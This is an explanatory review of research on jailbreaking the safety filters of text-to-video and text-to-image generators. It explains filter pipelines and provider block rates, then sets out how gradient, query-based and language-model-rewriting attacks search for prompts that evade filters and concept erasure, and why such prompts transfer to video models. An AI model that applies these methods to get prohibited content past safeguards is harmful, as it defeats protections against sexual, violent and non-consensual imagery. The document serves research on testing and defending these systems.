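# Optimized and transferred jailbreak prompts against text-to-video models

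## What does it take to jailbreak a text-to-video generator?

A text-to-video generator is a model that turns a written prompt into a short video, now often with sound. Companies that offer these models typically ban sexual content, graphic violence and the likeness of people who never agreed to appear, and they enforce the bans with safety filters around the model. A jailbreak prompt gets past those filters and still yields the forbidden video. Anyone can try to write one by hand, but much of the research uses a program that proposes a prompt, observes how the service responds, and revises the prompt until something works or the budget runs out.

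The target system is the generator and its filters. The original request is the openly prohibited prompt that the attacker starts from, and a query is one submission of a prompt to the target system.

### One prompt, start to finish

Take a service that bans balloons, and a user who asks it for a red balloon drifting over a park.

The prompt first meets an input filter. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common designs as a classifier that labels the text, or a numerical representation of it, as safe or unsafe, or a list of banned words. Either would stop the balloon request before the model generates any video. Google's video generator, Veo, then returns an error message that the prompt might violate policy, according to Google Cloud. The message can include a support code, and Google publishes a table matching codes to categories such as violence,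 hate or celebrity likeness.

A prompt that passes the filter may not reach the generator in the user's words. Some services first send it to a language model, which adds camera movements, sound effects and other detail, because fuller descriptions give better videos. Veo 2 does this by default, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*. Developers can switch the rewriter off, and the service returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Rewriting makes the result of an attack harder to predict, because a jailbreak prompt may depend on its exact wording. The rewriter could drop the phrase that made it effective, or explicitly mention the balloon that the user had only hinted at.

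Next comes the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into the vectors that steer generation (models differ in which kind of encoder they use). Generation itself starts from random noise. The noise fills a latent tensor, a compressed array of numbers that stands for the whole clip at once, and the model removes some of it at each of $T$ steps. Peng and colleagues write the process as

$$p_\theta(z_{0:T-1}\mid d)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,\,d)$$

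where $z_t$ is the latent clip with $t$ denoising steps still to go, $d$ is the text condition and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A decoder then turns the clean latent $z_0$ into frames. The model never finishes one frame and moves on to the next: every step adjusts all the frames together, so the end of the clip constrains the beginning as much as the other way round.

The output filter is the last safeguard. In the typical design that Peng and colleagues describe, it samples frames from the finished video, runs an image classifier on each, and blocks the whole video if any frame is flagged. Content that appears only between two sampled frames would escape this filter. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a more extensive system, in which safety models checked the video frames, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene, and a multimodal model trained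 to reason about OpenAI's content policies could block the video.

What the user sees at this stage varies. A Veo customer can request several videos at once, and if fewer come back than requested, the output filter has blocked the rest. In OpenAI's sample code for Sora's API, a program checked the job every two seconds and reported a failure if it ended with any status other than "completed". Peng and colleagues mention in passing that the service may also return a sanitized video, such as a park with no balloon in it, without an error.

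### Passing the filters is half of it

That last case shows why a jailbreak needs two conditions. The prompt has to pass every filter in the target system, and the video that comes back has to contain what the original request asked for. A user who asks the balloon-banning service for an empty park at noon meets the first condition and gets nothing of interest. A string of nonsense syllables might do the same. A prompt that describes the balloon without using any banned word may well produce a balloon, but then the output filter gets its turn, and if it catches the balloon the user is left with a refusal. Only a prompt that clears both filters and still puts the balloon on screen counts. (How much balloon, for how long and in whose judgment are matters on which papers differ.)

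A low rate of unsafe output can mean that a text-to-video generator has a good filter or that it is bad at generating video, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two. In 2024, Miao, Zhu and colleagues, in *T2VSafetyBench*, ran the same 689 unsafe prompts through nine generators and recorded how often an unsafe video came out. Two of the nine, Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan, had no means of detecting sexual or otherwise unsafe content. With GPT-4o as the judge, Open-Sora had the highest average rate of unsafe videos, 58.0%, while Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest, 22.3%, below every commercial product in the test. Miao and colleagues attributed much of Open-Sora-Plan's low rate to its limited ability, since it often failed to grasp what the prompt implied or could not draw it recognizably.

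Filters did matter for pornography prompts. Runway's Gen3 and Stable Video Diffusion, which both check the finished video, produced no unsafe videos from them. Pika, which at the time had only a preliminary check on the text, produced unsafe videos for 22.4% of these prompts, and Open-Sora did so for 41.2%. The filters were much less effective against violence. Gen3 produced unsafe videos for 37.8% of the violence prompts and Stable Video Diffusion for 55.6%, without a jailbreak search against either model.

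A generator can also fail the second condition because of its training. Google and OpenAI both filter their training videos for safety, and a model trained on few examples of something will draw it badly, however cleverly the prompt is worded.

### Who is attacking, and with what access

Most papers on commercial services assume the attacker is an outsider with an account and black-box access, meaning no view of the weights, the training data or the design of the filters. In Peng and colleagues' version, the attacker submits prompts through the API, learns whether each one led to a video or a refusal, and may use a language model to draft the next attempt. Video generation is slow and providers often charge for each query, so the attacker can make only a limited number of attempts. Real services sometimes reveal more than Peng and colleagues assume. For example, Veo's support codes can show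 which policy a prompt triggered.

Someone who downloads an open-weights model has white-box access, meaning they can inspect the weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. They can also delete any filter that came with the download, so they can usually get the video they want by asking for it directly. Jailbreaking an open model therefore makes sense mainly as an experiment, in which the researcher attaches a filter, chooses how strict it is, and can generate as many videos as the hardware allows. The results are easier to repeat than those from a commercial service, but they apply to the researcher's filter, which may be weaker or stronger than the ones companies use.

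The third party is the developer that attacks its own model before release. OpenAI ran its test prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, roughly one that does not refuse, and then checked whether the production filters caught the unsafe results. This tested the filters separately from the generator. Outsiders cannot run this test. They see only the two combined, and often cannot tell which one was responsible when a query fails.

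### The systems under attack

Seven of the generators that recur in research on these attacks are hosted services, which outsiders reach through a website or a programming interface: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance, MiniMax's Hailuo, Luma AI's Ray and Pika. Their makers run the filters. Peng and colleagues describe a text filter and a video filter as the common arrangement, but practice has varied, and Pika checks only text. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that Kling refused prompts containing politically sensitive keywords, which helped lower its rate of unsafe videos in that category to 3.3%. None of the nine generators they tested had a specific safeguard for public figures.

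The other four have public weights: Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Zhipu AI's CogVideoX, and Open-Sora, an open project named after OpenAI's Sora. Anyone who runs these models on their own hardware decides whether to use a filter, so researchers testing ways to bypass filters have to add them. A model with public weights can still come with a filter, though. Stable Video Diffusion is downloadable, and it had the cleanest record on sexual content in the 2024 test.

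OpenAI closed the Sora 2 website and app on April 26, 2026, and scheduled the API to shut down on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), now carries a notice that the product is no longer available. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model and the app were among the projects cut for using too much server capacity and, according to its headline, that OpenAI plans to bring Sora back. For now, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the published attacks on Sora 2 to check their reported success rates.

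Google DeepMind still offers Veo 3.1, and its *Veo 3.1* page presents it as the company's leading video generation model. Google introduced a second line, Gemini Omni Flash, in May 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that on November 5 Google announced a successor that makes clips of up to 15 seconds and lets users edit them over several turns of conversation. Multi-turn editing changes the problem for both attackers and defenders, because the attacks described so far put everything into one prompt, and a filter that reads one prompt at a time could miss a balloon that a user assembles over five edits.

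The version matters for the other services too. Peng and colleagues attacked "Kling v1", and Kuaishou has released several newer versions since. A success rate applies only to the version tested, with the filters its maker was running at the time. On Veo it can also depend on the customer, because developers can configure some of the safety settings, Google allows certain projects to depict children or celebrities, and the options for generating people vary by region. On Google's developer forum, matstops asked in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* why a paid request had failed. The reply listed the restrictions for Europe and the Middle East, and added that finished videos are also checked for memorized training material. So a video can be blocked for reasons unrelated to the ban an attacker is testing.

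### What the providers report

OpenAI published block rates for Sora 2. Its testers collected thousands of adversarial prompts, generated videos from them, and measured the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked at the output stage and the share of harmless videos that they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
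| Nudity and sexual content showing a real person | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity and sexual content showing no real person | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Graphic violence | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The self-harm filter was the strictest and also wrongly blocked the most harmless videos. It missed 3 unsafe videos in 1,000 and blocked 54 harmless ones. A company can make a filter miss fewer unsafe videos by letting it block more harmless ones, so a block rate is of little use without the matching false alarm rate.

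OpenAI's 95.10% for the violence filter is a rate per video over a fixed set of prompts, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) in research papers is usually the share of original requests for which an attack succeeds, often after many attempts at each. An attacker could therefore succeed on more than 5% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of getting past the filter, twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one video will probably catch a similar one, and the input filter, which these figures leave out, would stop some attempts earlier. But an automated search can use failed attempts to improve later ones, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't capture. OpenAI had also used its red teamers' findings to tune the filters, so the test may overstate how well they would work against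 a new attacker.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists "advanced production filters", test attacks by specialist teams outside the development group, automated test attacks at scale, and an invisible watermark called SynthID, but it gives no block rates. The watermark helps people identify a video as AI-made but doesn't stop anyone from making it.

### The prompts most experiments start from

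An attack needs original requests to work on, and most experiments on video generators take theirs from T2VSafetyBench, which Miao and colleagues built for their 2024 comparison. It contains 5,151 prompts in 14 categories. Five cover what appears on screen: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content. Four cover rights and the law, namely public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, and copyright and trademarks. Another two cover illegal activities and misinformation. The remaining three are specific to video, where a sequence can be harmful even if each frame looks harmless. The harm may come from an action that unfolds over time, from one thing turning into another, or from elements that take on a meaning together, as when a billboard shows one half of a banned word and then the other.

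Services police some categories much more firmly than others. Many of the copyright prompts put a famous brand in an ordinary scene, and Gen3 produced a violation for every public-figure prompt in the 2024 test without any attack. Success rates in an experiment that samples heavily from such categories will be high for almost any method, and even with no attack at all.

The prompts also have mixed origins. Of these, 2,841 come from existing collections, and most of those are prompts that real users had typed into video generators. For 665 of the 2,841, the researchers started from unsafe images and wrote a matching prompt for each. GPT-4 generated another 1,558. The last 752 are the output of three earlier jailbreak methods, all designed for models that make still images. Anyone who samples from the full set can therefore test an attack on an "original request" that another attack has already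 rewritten.

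## How are jailbreak prompts optimised against image generators?

Attacks on video generators draw heavily on research into text-to-image generators. The main papers date from 2023 and 2024, and most of them tested attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator. Some methods need a copy of the text encoder, some need the whole generator and its gradients, and others need only the responses to submitted prompts.

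These attacks also target different safeguards. Some try to pass filters, while others target concept erasure, which changes the image generator so that it no longer draws a certain thing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes a common method, in which the developer retrains the model to respond to the unwanted concept the way the original model responded to a harmless one. A request for a balloon might then produce a kite. The prompt isn't refused, so the attacker only has to get the model to draw the balloon again. A high success rate against an erased model is therefore weak evidence that the same prompts would get past a filter.

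### Matching the text encoder

Stable Diffusion usually uses the text encoder from CLIP, a public model that relates images to text. If the encoder turns two prompts into nearly the same vectors, the prompts should produce similar images, even if they share no words. Anyone with a copy of the encoder can look for such prompts without generating any images.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, did this with a gradient search. Write $p_{\text{tar}}$ for the original request, $p_{\text{adv}}$ for the jailbreak prompt, $\tau$ for the text encoder and $W$ for a list of sensitive words. The search solves

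$$\max_{p_{\text{adv}}}\ \cos\big(\tau(p_{\text{tar}}),\,\tau(p_{\text{adv}})\big)\quad\text{with no word of } W \text{ in } p_{\text{adv}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search starts with a string of random tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the program uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the cosine, and shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates. It then builds a batch of candidate prompts from the shortlists, computes the actual cosine for each, and starts the next round from the best one. Tokens on the sensitive list get a gradient of minus infinity, which keeps them off the shortlists.

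Suppose an encoder described each prompt with only two numbers (CLIP uses hundreds), and a request for a red balloon over a park came out as (0.8, 0.6). The search cannot use the word "balloon". A candidate prompt for an empty park has the vector (0, 1). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Another candidate, a jumble of tokens, has the vector (0.6, 0.8), also of length 1, and scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The search keeps the jumble because it scores higher, though no person would read it as a request for a balloon.

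Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, used the encoder differently. Their method first works out which direction in the embedding space corresponds to a concept. It takes $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the concept $c$ is present, subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and averages the differences:

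$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\{f(P_i^{c})-f(P_i^{\text{not }c})\big\}$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder. The method adds this direction to the vector of some prompt $P$, with a strength $\eta$, and looks for a string $\hat P$ of $K$ tokens that lands as close as possible to the result:

$$\min_{\hat P}\ \big\|f(\hat P)-\big(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\big)\big\|^2$$

In the two-number encoder, suppose the balloon pairs differ by (0.7, −0.1) on average. Adding this difference once to the empty park gives a target of (0.7, 0.9). The squared distance from the target is 0.02 for the jumble at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.50 for the unchanged park prompt. Hsu and colleagues searched for prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of prompts and repeatedly recombines and mutates them. They started with 200 random prompts and ran the algorithm for 3,000 generations.

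The strength $\eta$ lets the attacker exaggerate the concept, which helps when a model has only partly forgotten it. On Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a version retrained to avoid nudity, the share of prompts that produced nude images rose from 12.63% to 35.79%. The search did nothing to avoid suspicious words, however. Hsu and colleagues report that Midjourney and DALL·E 2, two hosted image generators, blocked nearly all the nudity prompts until someone changed the sensitive words. (They also tried a few prompts on a video generator, Runway's Gen-2.)

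MMA-Diffusion does avoid such words, and its published results look much stronger. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made at least one unsafe image in four attempts for 83.37% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, averaged over three automatic detectors. The same prompts reached 73.70% on the newer Stable Diffusion XL, which has different text encoders. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompts transfer because encoders trained on similar data learn similar embedding spaces.

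They also report success rates of 83.33% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, another hosted service. These rates come from 30 original requests with ten jailbreak prompts each, and a request counted as a success if at least one of its ten prompts worked. Counted per prompt, the results for sexual content on Midjourney were far lower. Of 50 prompts, 22% passed the filter and 18% of those produced the content, which amounts to two prompts. Midjourney had no effective ban on public figures, and every prompt in that category passed, yet only 48.57% succeeded. The attack had removed the person's name, so the encoder match could be with somebody associated with that person instead. Prompts aimed at Joe Biden often produced images of Barack Obama.

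The method assumes that the input filter is a list of words. A filter that classifies the meaning of a prompt is harder to evade, and one that uses the same embeddings as the generator may be the hardest, because the jumbled prompt that scores 0.96 resembles a balloon request to the filter almost as much as it does to the generator. The odd wording can also make a prompt easier to detect. *DiffGuard* (2024) tested ten versions of a text classifier on MMA-Diffusion's prompts. Eight of them missed at most 1.8% of the jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged at most 10.2% of the safe ones.

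### Following the gradient through the generator

An encoder match can't account for what happens after the encoder. If a developer has retrained only the denoising network, the prompt with the best match to "balloon" may still produce an image of a kite. Two attacks from 2023 therefore also calculate gradients through the denoising network, which requires white-box access.

Both rely on the way these networks learn. In training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent version of a picture, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption $c$. Training minimises the error

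$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\|^2\big]$$

by changing the weights $\theta$. A caption that fits the picture helps the network predict the noise, so the error also measures how well a caption fits. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and change the caption instead.

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, ran two networks side by side: the original, with weights $\theta$, and the safeguarded one, with weights $\theta'$. The original draws a picture from the prohibited request $P$. The program adds noise to that picture and searches for a prompt $P^*$ that makes the safeguarded network predict the same noise as the original did:

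$$\mathcal L=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,P,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,P^*,t)\big\|^2$$

This attack is close to concept erasure run backwards. It follows the gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to the vectors of the prompt's tokens. A small step along the gradient usually ends between real tokens, at a vector that doesn't match any text a user could type. So the program keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, rounds each vector to the nearest real token, computes the gradient at the rounded version, and applies the step to the continuous copy. It takes 3,000 steps and tests the current prompt every 50.

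Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, removed the need for the original network. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, starts from a picture of the forbidden thing, which can come from the internet and need not match the request exactly. It treats the safeguarded network as a classifier and asks which prompt it would consider the likeliest label for that picture. By Bayes' rule, with every label equally likely beforehand, the probability of a label grows as its denoising error shrinks relative to the errors of the other labels. Zhang and colleagues then bound this expression with Jensen's inequality, which separates out the errors of the other labels. Those don't depend on the jailbreak prompt $c'$ and drop out, leaving

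$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_{\text{tgt},t}\mid c')\|^2\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ are the safeguarded weights and $x_{\text{tgt},t}$ is the target picture with noise added. It is the training error again, with the caption as the unknown. The gradient now runs through one network instead of requiring a second one to supply the target, and the attack changes little of the prompt: it puts three to five tokens in front of the original wording.

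Chin and colleagues compared their gradient-based search with crude alternatives, on requests that the safeguarded model had handled safely. The gradient helped a lot against ESD, where a 16-token prompt from the search brought back nudity for 50.65% of requests, while inserting random tokens into the original prompt did so for 14.13%. Against SLD-Max, a defence that steers the image away from unsafe concepts during generation, the same search reached only 25.67%, slightly less than the 27.74% reached by shuffling the words of the request.

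SLD-Max was less robust than its 25.67% attack success rate suggests. When Chin and colleagues switched the safeguard off during the search for prompts and back on for the test, the rate rose to 40.98%. Working prompts already existed, but the safeguard had distorted the gradient and made them harder to find. A weak result from a gradient attack can therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the model is secure.

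Neither attack accounts for input filters, and neither can run directly on a hosted service. Chin and colleagues instead took the prompts that had worked on all four of their safeguarded models and tried them on other image generators. The prompts succeeded 56.14% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3.

### Working from responses alone

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still learn from refusals. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) describe *SneakyPrompt* as the first automated framework for jailbreaking image generators behind safety filters. It starts with a blocked prompt and repeatedly queries the target system, replacing the sensitive words with other tokens. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the replacements, so those that lead to a good result become more probable in later attempts and those that lead to a refusal become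 less so.

The replacements are often invented strings rather than words. A filter may not block such a string, but the text encoder still turns it into vectors, and some strings end up close to the banned concept. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) notes that these tokens look unnatural, which makes the prompts easier to detect. SneakyPrompt also uses up a query for each of the service's responses it learns from, whereas the encoder attacks MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell can finish their searches before sending anything to the service.

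The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which Deng and Chen published in 2023, avoids strange tokens by having a language model rewrite the request. The language model splits the scene into its elements, describes each in harmless terms, and joins the descriptions into a new prompt. For the balloon, it might describe a shape, a material, a string and the sky behind them, which the image generator then combines. Each phrase can be harmless on its own, so a filter would have to detect what the phrases describe together.

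Rewriting a prompt with a language model needs no gradients and can need very few queries, because the rewriting doesn't depend on the service's responses. Success depends on whether the language model cooperates and how clearly the descriptions identify the object, since a round, light thing on a string could also be a paper lantern. Later work added more feedback. *TYPO* (2026) mentions JailFuzzer, which uses the software-testing technique of mutating inputs until something breaks, and Inception, which spreads a request over several turns with a model that remembers the conversation.

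### Cheaper searches and readable prompts

The 2023 attacks start over for every request, and many of their prompts read as gibberish. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by training a language model to write the attacks. For each harmless training prompt, a search builds an ending of up to 15 tokens, one token at a time. It scores an ending higher if the resulting images resemble a set of unsafe pictures and if a second language model rates the text as plausible, and lower if the ending contains words on a banned list. The method then trains the language model on the endings that worked, so that it can write an ending for a new prompt without another search.

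Liu and colleagues compared this with the older attacks, discarding any prompt that contained a listed word. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. At a perplexity of 167, the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 167 equally likely ones.

| Attack | Average perplexity | Time on the test prompts | Success against ESD, nudity |
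|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 11,646 | 27.5 hours | 2.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2,776 | 33.0 hours | 18.5% |
| Prompting4Debugging | 4,599 | 76.5 hours | 41.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 167 | 41 seconds | 61.5% |

The 41 seconds exclude 13.5 hours of training. AutoPrompt was still the fastest with training included, and its advantage grows with the number of prompts. With the published settings, the search scores 12 candidates for the first token and 48 for each of the other 14, so each training prompt requires 684 images. Generating that many is practical on a local model but expensive on a service that charges per image.

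Zhang and colleagues had reported that UnlearnDiffAtk was more effective than Prompting4Debugging, but in this table it does less than half as well. Liu and colleagues counted a success by either of Prompting4Debugging's two variants, which may partly explain the reversal. Ring-A-Bell falls to 2.0%, from the 35.79% that its own paper reports against the same kind of model. This drop is consistent with its tendency to use sensitive words, because the comparison discarded prompts containing them.

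AutoPrompt trailed Prompting4Debugging in three of eight comparisons, including two of the four on violence. Some of its success also had little to do with the search, because each prompt received a fixed, suggestive phrase before the language model added its own text. That phrase alone succeeded on 32% of the nudity prompts against ESD. Against AdvUnlearn, a model retrained to resist jailbreak prompts, the phrase alone reached 19.5%, compared with 9.5% for Prompting4Debugging. AutoPrompt's task is also easier than jailbreaking a specific request, because it adds unsafe content to a harmless prompt and doesn't have to reproduce a particular prohibited scene. The printed examples consist of ordinary English words but are rambling.

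Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, kept a specific request and did without a large language model. Their method deletes the listed words from the request to get a clean version, then learns two probability distributions over prompts, $N_t$ close to the original and $N_c$ close to the clean version. It draws jailbreak prompts from a mixture of the two:

$$p_\alpha=\alpha N_t+(1-\alpha)N_c$$

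In the second stage the program adjusts only $\alpha$, a single number between 0 and 1. It submits a batch of prompts and gives each a reward based on how explicit a detector rates the image. A prompt that a filter blocks gets nothing for explicitness. The program then shifts $\alpha$ toward whichever distribution tends to produce the better-rewarded prompts. The search therefore optimises for both passing the filters and showing the content, whereas MMA-Diffusion optimises a similarity and relies on that to produce a jailbreak.

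JANUS took an average of 88 seconds on a graphics card per successful jailbreak of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 1,551 for MMA-Diffusion, which uses gradient search, and 82 for SneakyPrompt, which is query-based. JANUS was therefore faster than gradient search, but not faster than query-based attacks in general. The larger difference was in how often prompts passed the input filter, a trained text classifier. 94.25% of JANUS's prompts passed, compared with 34% of SneakyPrompt's and 7.65% of MMA-Diffusion's. With eight images per prompt, the overall success rate was 43.15% for JANUS, 11.24% for SneakyPrompt and 4.00% for MMA-Diffusion.

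The paper's main comparison is less reliable. It reports an overall success rate of 25.30% for QF-Attack, the best earlier method. Zheng and colleagues define overall success as the share of prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the share of those that pass the image filter with unsafe content. For QF-Attack, that is 37.00% × 28.65%, or 10.6%. JANUS's lead is larger under this formula than the paper claims, but at least one of these figures must be wrong or counted by another rule. The paper also gives two different success rates for JANUS on DALL·E 3, 3.39% in one table and 1.39% in another.

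On Midjourney, JANUS succeeded with 2.59% of its prompts and MMA-Diffusion with 1.47%. MMA-Diffusion's own paper reported 83.33% for Midjourney in 2023, but most of the gap comes from how success was counted. The older figure covers six kinds of content and allows ten prompts per request. The comparable per-prompt figure for sexual content was 3.96%. Midjourney's filters may well have improved in between.

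Some of the latest attacks on image generators, including *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) and *TYPO*, aim to produce pictures containing legible harmful text, whereas earlier attacks aimed to produce a prohibited object or scene. If balloons were banned, the result could be a photograph of a noticeboard with instructions for making a balloon, which an output filter that looks only for balloons would miss.

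## Why might a prompt found on an image generator also work on a video generator?

Several early video generators add motion layers to Stable Diffusion, the image generator these attacks usually target. AnimateDiff, for example, adds a module to Stable Diffusion 1.5 to keep successive frames consistent. Both models use the same text encoder, so they convert a prompt into the same vectors, and a jailbreak prompt tuned to those vectors has a good chance of working on both. Most newer video generators use other encoders, which may give the tuned prompt a different meaning.

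### The condition for transfer

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, write an image generator as two functions in a row. The text encoder $\tau$ turns the prompt $p$ into vectors $z$, and the rest of the model, $G$, turns $z$ and some random noise into a picture. $G$ never receives the words themselves. The chance that the picture shows a concept $c$ therefore depends on the prompt only through $z$:

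$$h(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_c(G(z))\big],\qquad z=\tau(p)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is 1 if the picture shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the average runs over the random noise.

The same description applies to a video generator, with its own encoder $\tau_V$ and function $h_V$. A jailbreak prompt $p$ found on an image generator also works on the video generator if $h_V(\tau_V(p))$ is high. In practice, $\tau_V$ has to map the prompt close to an explicit request for the same content, and the video generator has to be able to generate that content. If both models use an identical encoder, the vectors are the same and only the second requirement remains.

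Vectors from different encoders can't be compared directly, so each prompt has to be compared with the request within each encoder. In the two-number encoder from the balloon example, the request for a balloon over a park has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the jumble of tokens has (0.6, 0.8), for a cosine of 0.96. If a plain description of a round, shiny thing on a string has the vector (0.28, 0.96), its cosine with the request is 0.80, so a search on this encoder picks the jumble. A second encoder might give the request (1, 0), the description (0.8, 0.6) and the jumble (0, 1). The description's cosine with the request would still be 0.80, but the jumble's would be 0.

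### Which encoders video generators use

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *VideoEraser* that image and video generators typically share a text encoder. This is true of the early models they tested, which are based on versions of Stable Diffusion, but not of the newest one, CogVideoX.

| Video generator | Text encoder | Relation to Stable Diffusion 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, LaVie | CLIP | Same encoder |
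| ModelScope, ZeroScope | CLIP, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Same type, trained separately |
| CogVideoX | T5 | Different type |
| Wan 2.2 | A multilingual version of T5 | Different type |
| HunyuanVideo | A multimodal language model, plus CLIP | Partly the same type |
| Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling | Not disclosed | Unknown |

CLIP learned by matching pictures to their captions. T5, a language model, learned by filling in missing stretches of text, without any pictures. A multimodal language model has learned from both pictures and text, but mainly to answer questions and hold conversations. All three types have to represent what a balloon is, but there is no particular reason to expect them to represent a string of nonsense in similar ways.

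The last row covers the services that attackers care about most. OpenAI, Google and Kuaishou have not said which encoders these services use, so outsiders can test whether a prompt works on them but can't check whether a matching encoder is the reason.

### Odd strings and ordinary sentences

Optimised strings should depend on the encoder more than ordinary sentences do, mainly because a gradient search selects them for their score on one encoder. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{75}$ possible strings of 16 tokens, hardly any of them sentences. With so many candidates, the string that scores best probably owes part of its score to quirks of that encoder, and other encoders have different quirks.

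The tokens may also change between models, because the attacker submits text and the second model's encoder splits it using its own vocabulary. A string of 16 tokens chosen for CLIP may become 25 different tokens in T5.

A fluent paraphrase relies on the ordinary meanings of words, which any encoder trained on language must learn. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack's rewritten requests are an example. They might even work better with a stronger encoder, which may be better at combining the separate descriptions into one object. But a new encoder can't make a vague description specific.

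Many published jailbreak prompts combine optimised tokens with the original request. UnlearnDiffAtk puts a few optimised tokens in front of the original wording, and one version of Prompting4Debugging inserts an optimised token for every three tokens of the request. Even if the optimised tokens have no effect on the new encoder, the request may produce the content without them. Success with such a prompt on another encoder is therefore weak evidence that the optimised part transferred.

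Prompt rewriting by the service should also disrupt odd strings much more than fluent descriptions. A language model can't interpret a string that resembles "balloon" only in CLIP's vectors, so its rewrite will probably lack the exact tokens that the attack depends on. It can expand a fluent description, which helps the generator but may also expose the request to any filter that checks the rewritten text.

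Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, provide some indirect evidence that added detail helps prohibited content get through. They retrained HunyuanVideo to stop generating nudity, then tested it on detailed prompts written by a language model. Nudity still appeared in 50.69% of frames when the retraining had used only simple prompts, compared with 12.73% when it had used similarly detailed ones. The test prompts were open requests, not jailbreak prompts, and the experiment did not measure how often a jailbreak prompt of either kind survives a service's rewriter.

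### Results with the same encoder

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues submitted published prompts from four attacks on image generators to AnimateDiff without any further search. NudeNet, a program that detects nudity in images, checked all 16 frames of each clip. An attack counted as successful if any frame scored above 0.6 for any of four categories of exposed body parts.

| Published prompts | Number of prompts | No defence | SAFREE | Negative prompt | VideoEraser |
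|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 tokens | 95 | 92.63% | 57.89% | 62.11% | 26.32% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 38 tokens | 95 | 93.68% | 63.16% | 54.74% | 34.74% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | 95 | 95.79% | 66.32% | 64.21% | 28.42% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 65.50% | 39.60% | 46.30% | 21.20% |
| Prompting4Debugging, 16 optimised tokens | 151 | 78.81% | 57.62% | 72.85% | 39.07% |
| Prompting4Debugging, tokens inserted into the request | 121 | 57.85% | 47.93% | 57.85% | 15.60% |
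| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 55.63% | 41.55% | 21.83% | 10.56% |

The tests in the "no defence" column used no input filter, no output filter and no attempt to remove the concept. The high rates therefore show that the meaning of these prompts carries over to AnimateDiff and that AnimateDiff can draw it, but not that the prompts would pass a filter. Ring-A-Bell's prompts often keep openly sexual words, and they may do best partly because there was no filter to block them.

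MMA-Diffusion's 65.50% is more informative, because that attack keeps listed sensitive words out of its prompts. Something else must have carried the content, and the shared encoder is the obvious candidate. The results for the two versions of Prompting4Debugging also fit this explanation, because the fully optimised strings did better than those that keep the original request. However, the two sets contain different requests, which weakens the comparison.

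The UnlearnDiffAtk row may not measure an attack. Xu and colleagues took the prompts from a file in the attack's code repository, and that file may contain the attack's starting requests rather than its finished prompts.

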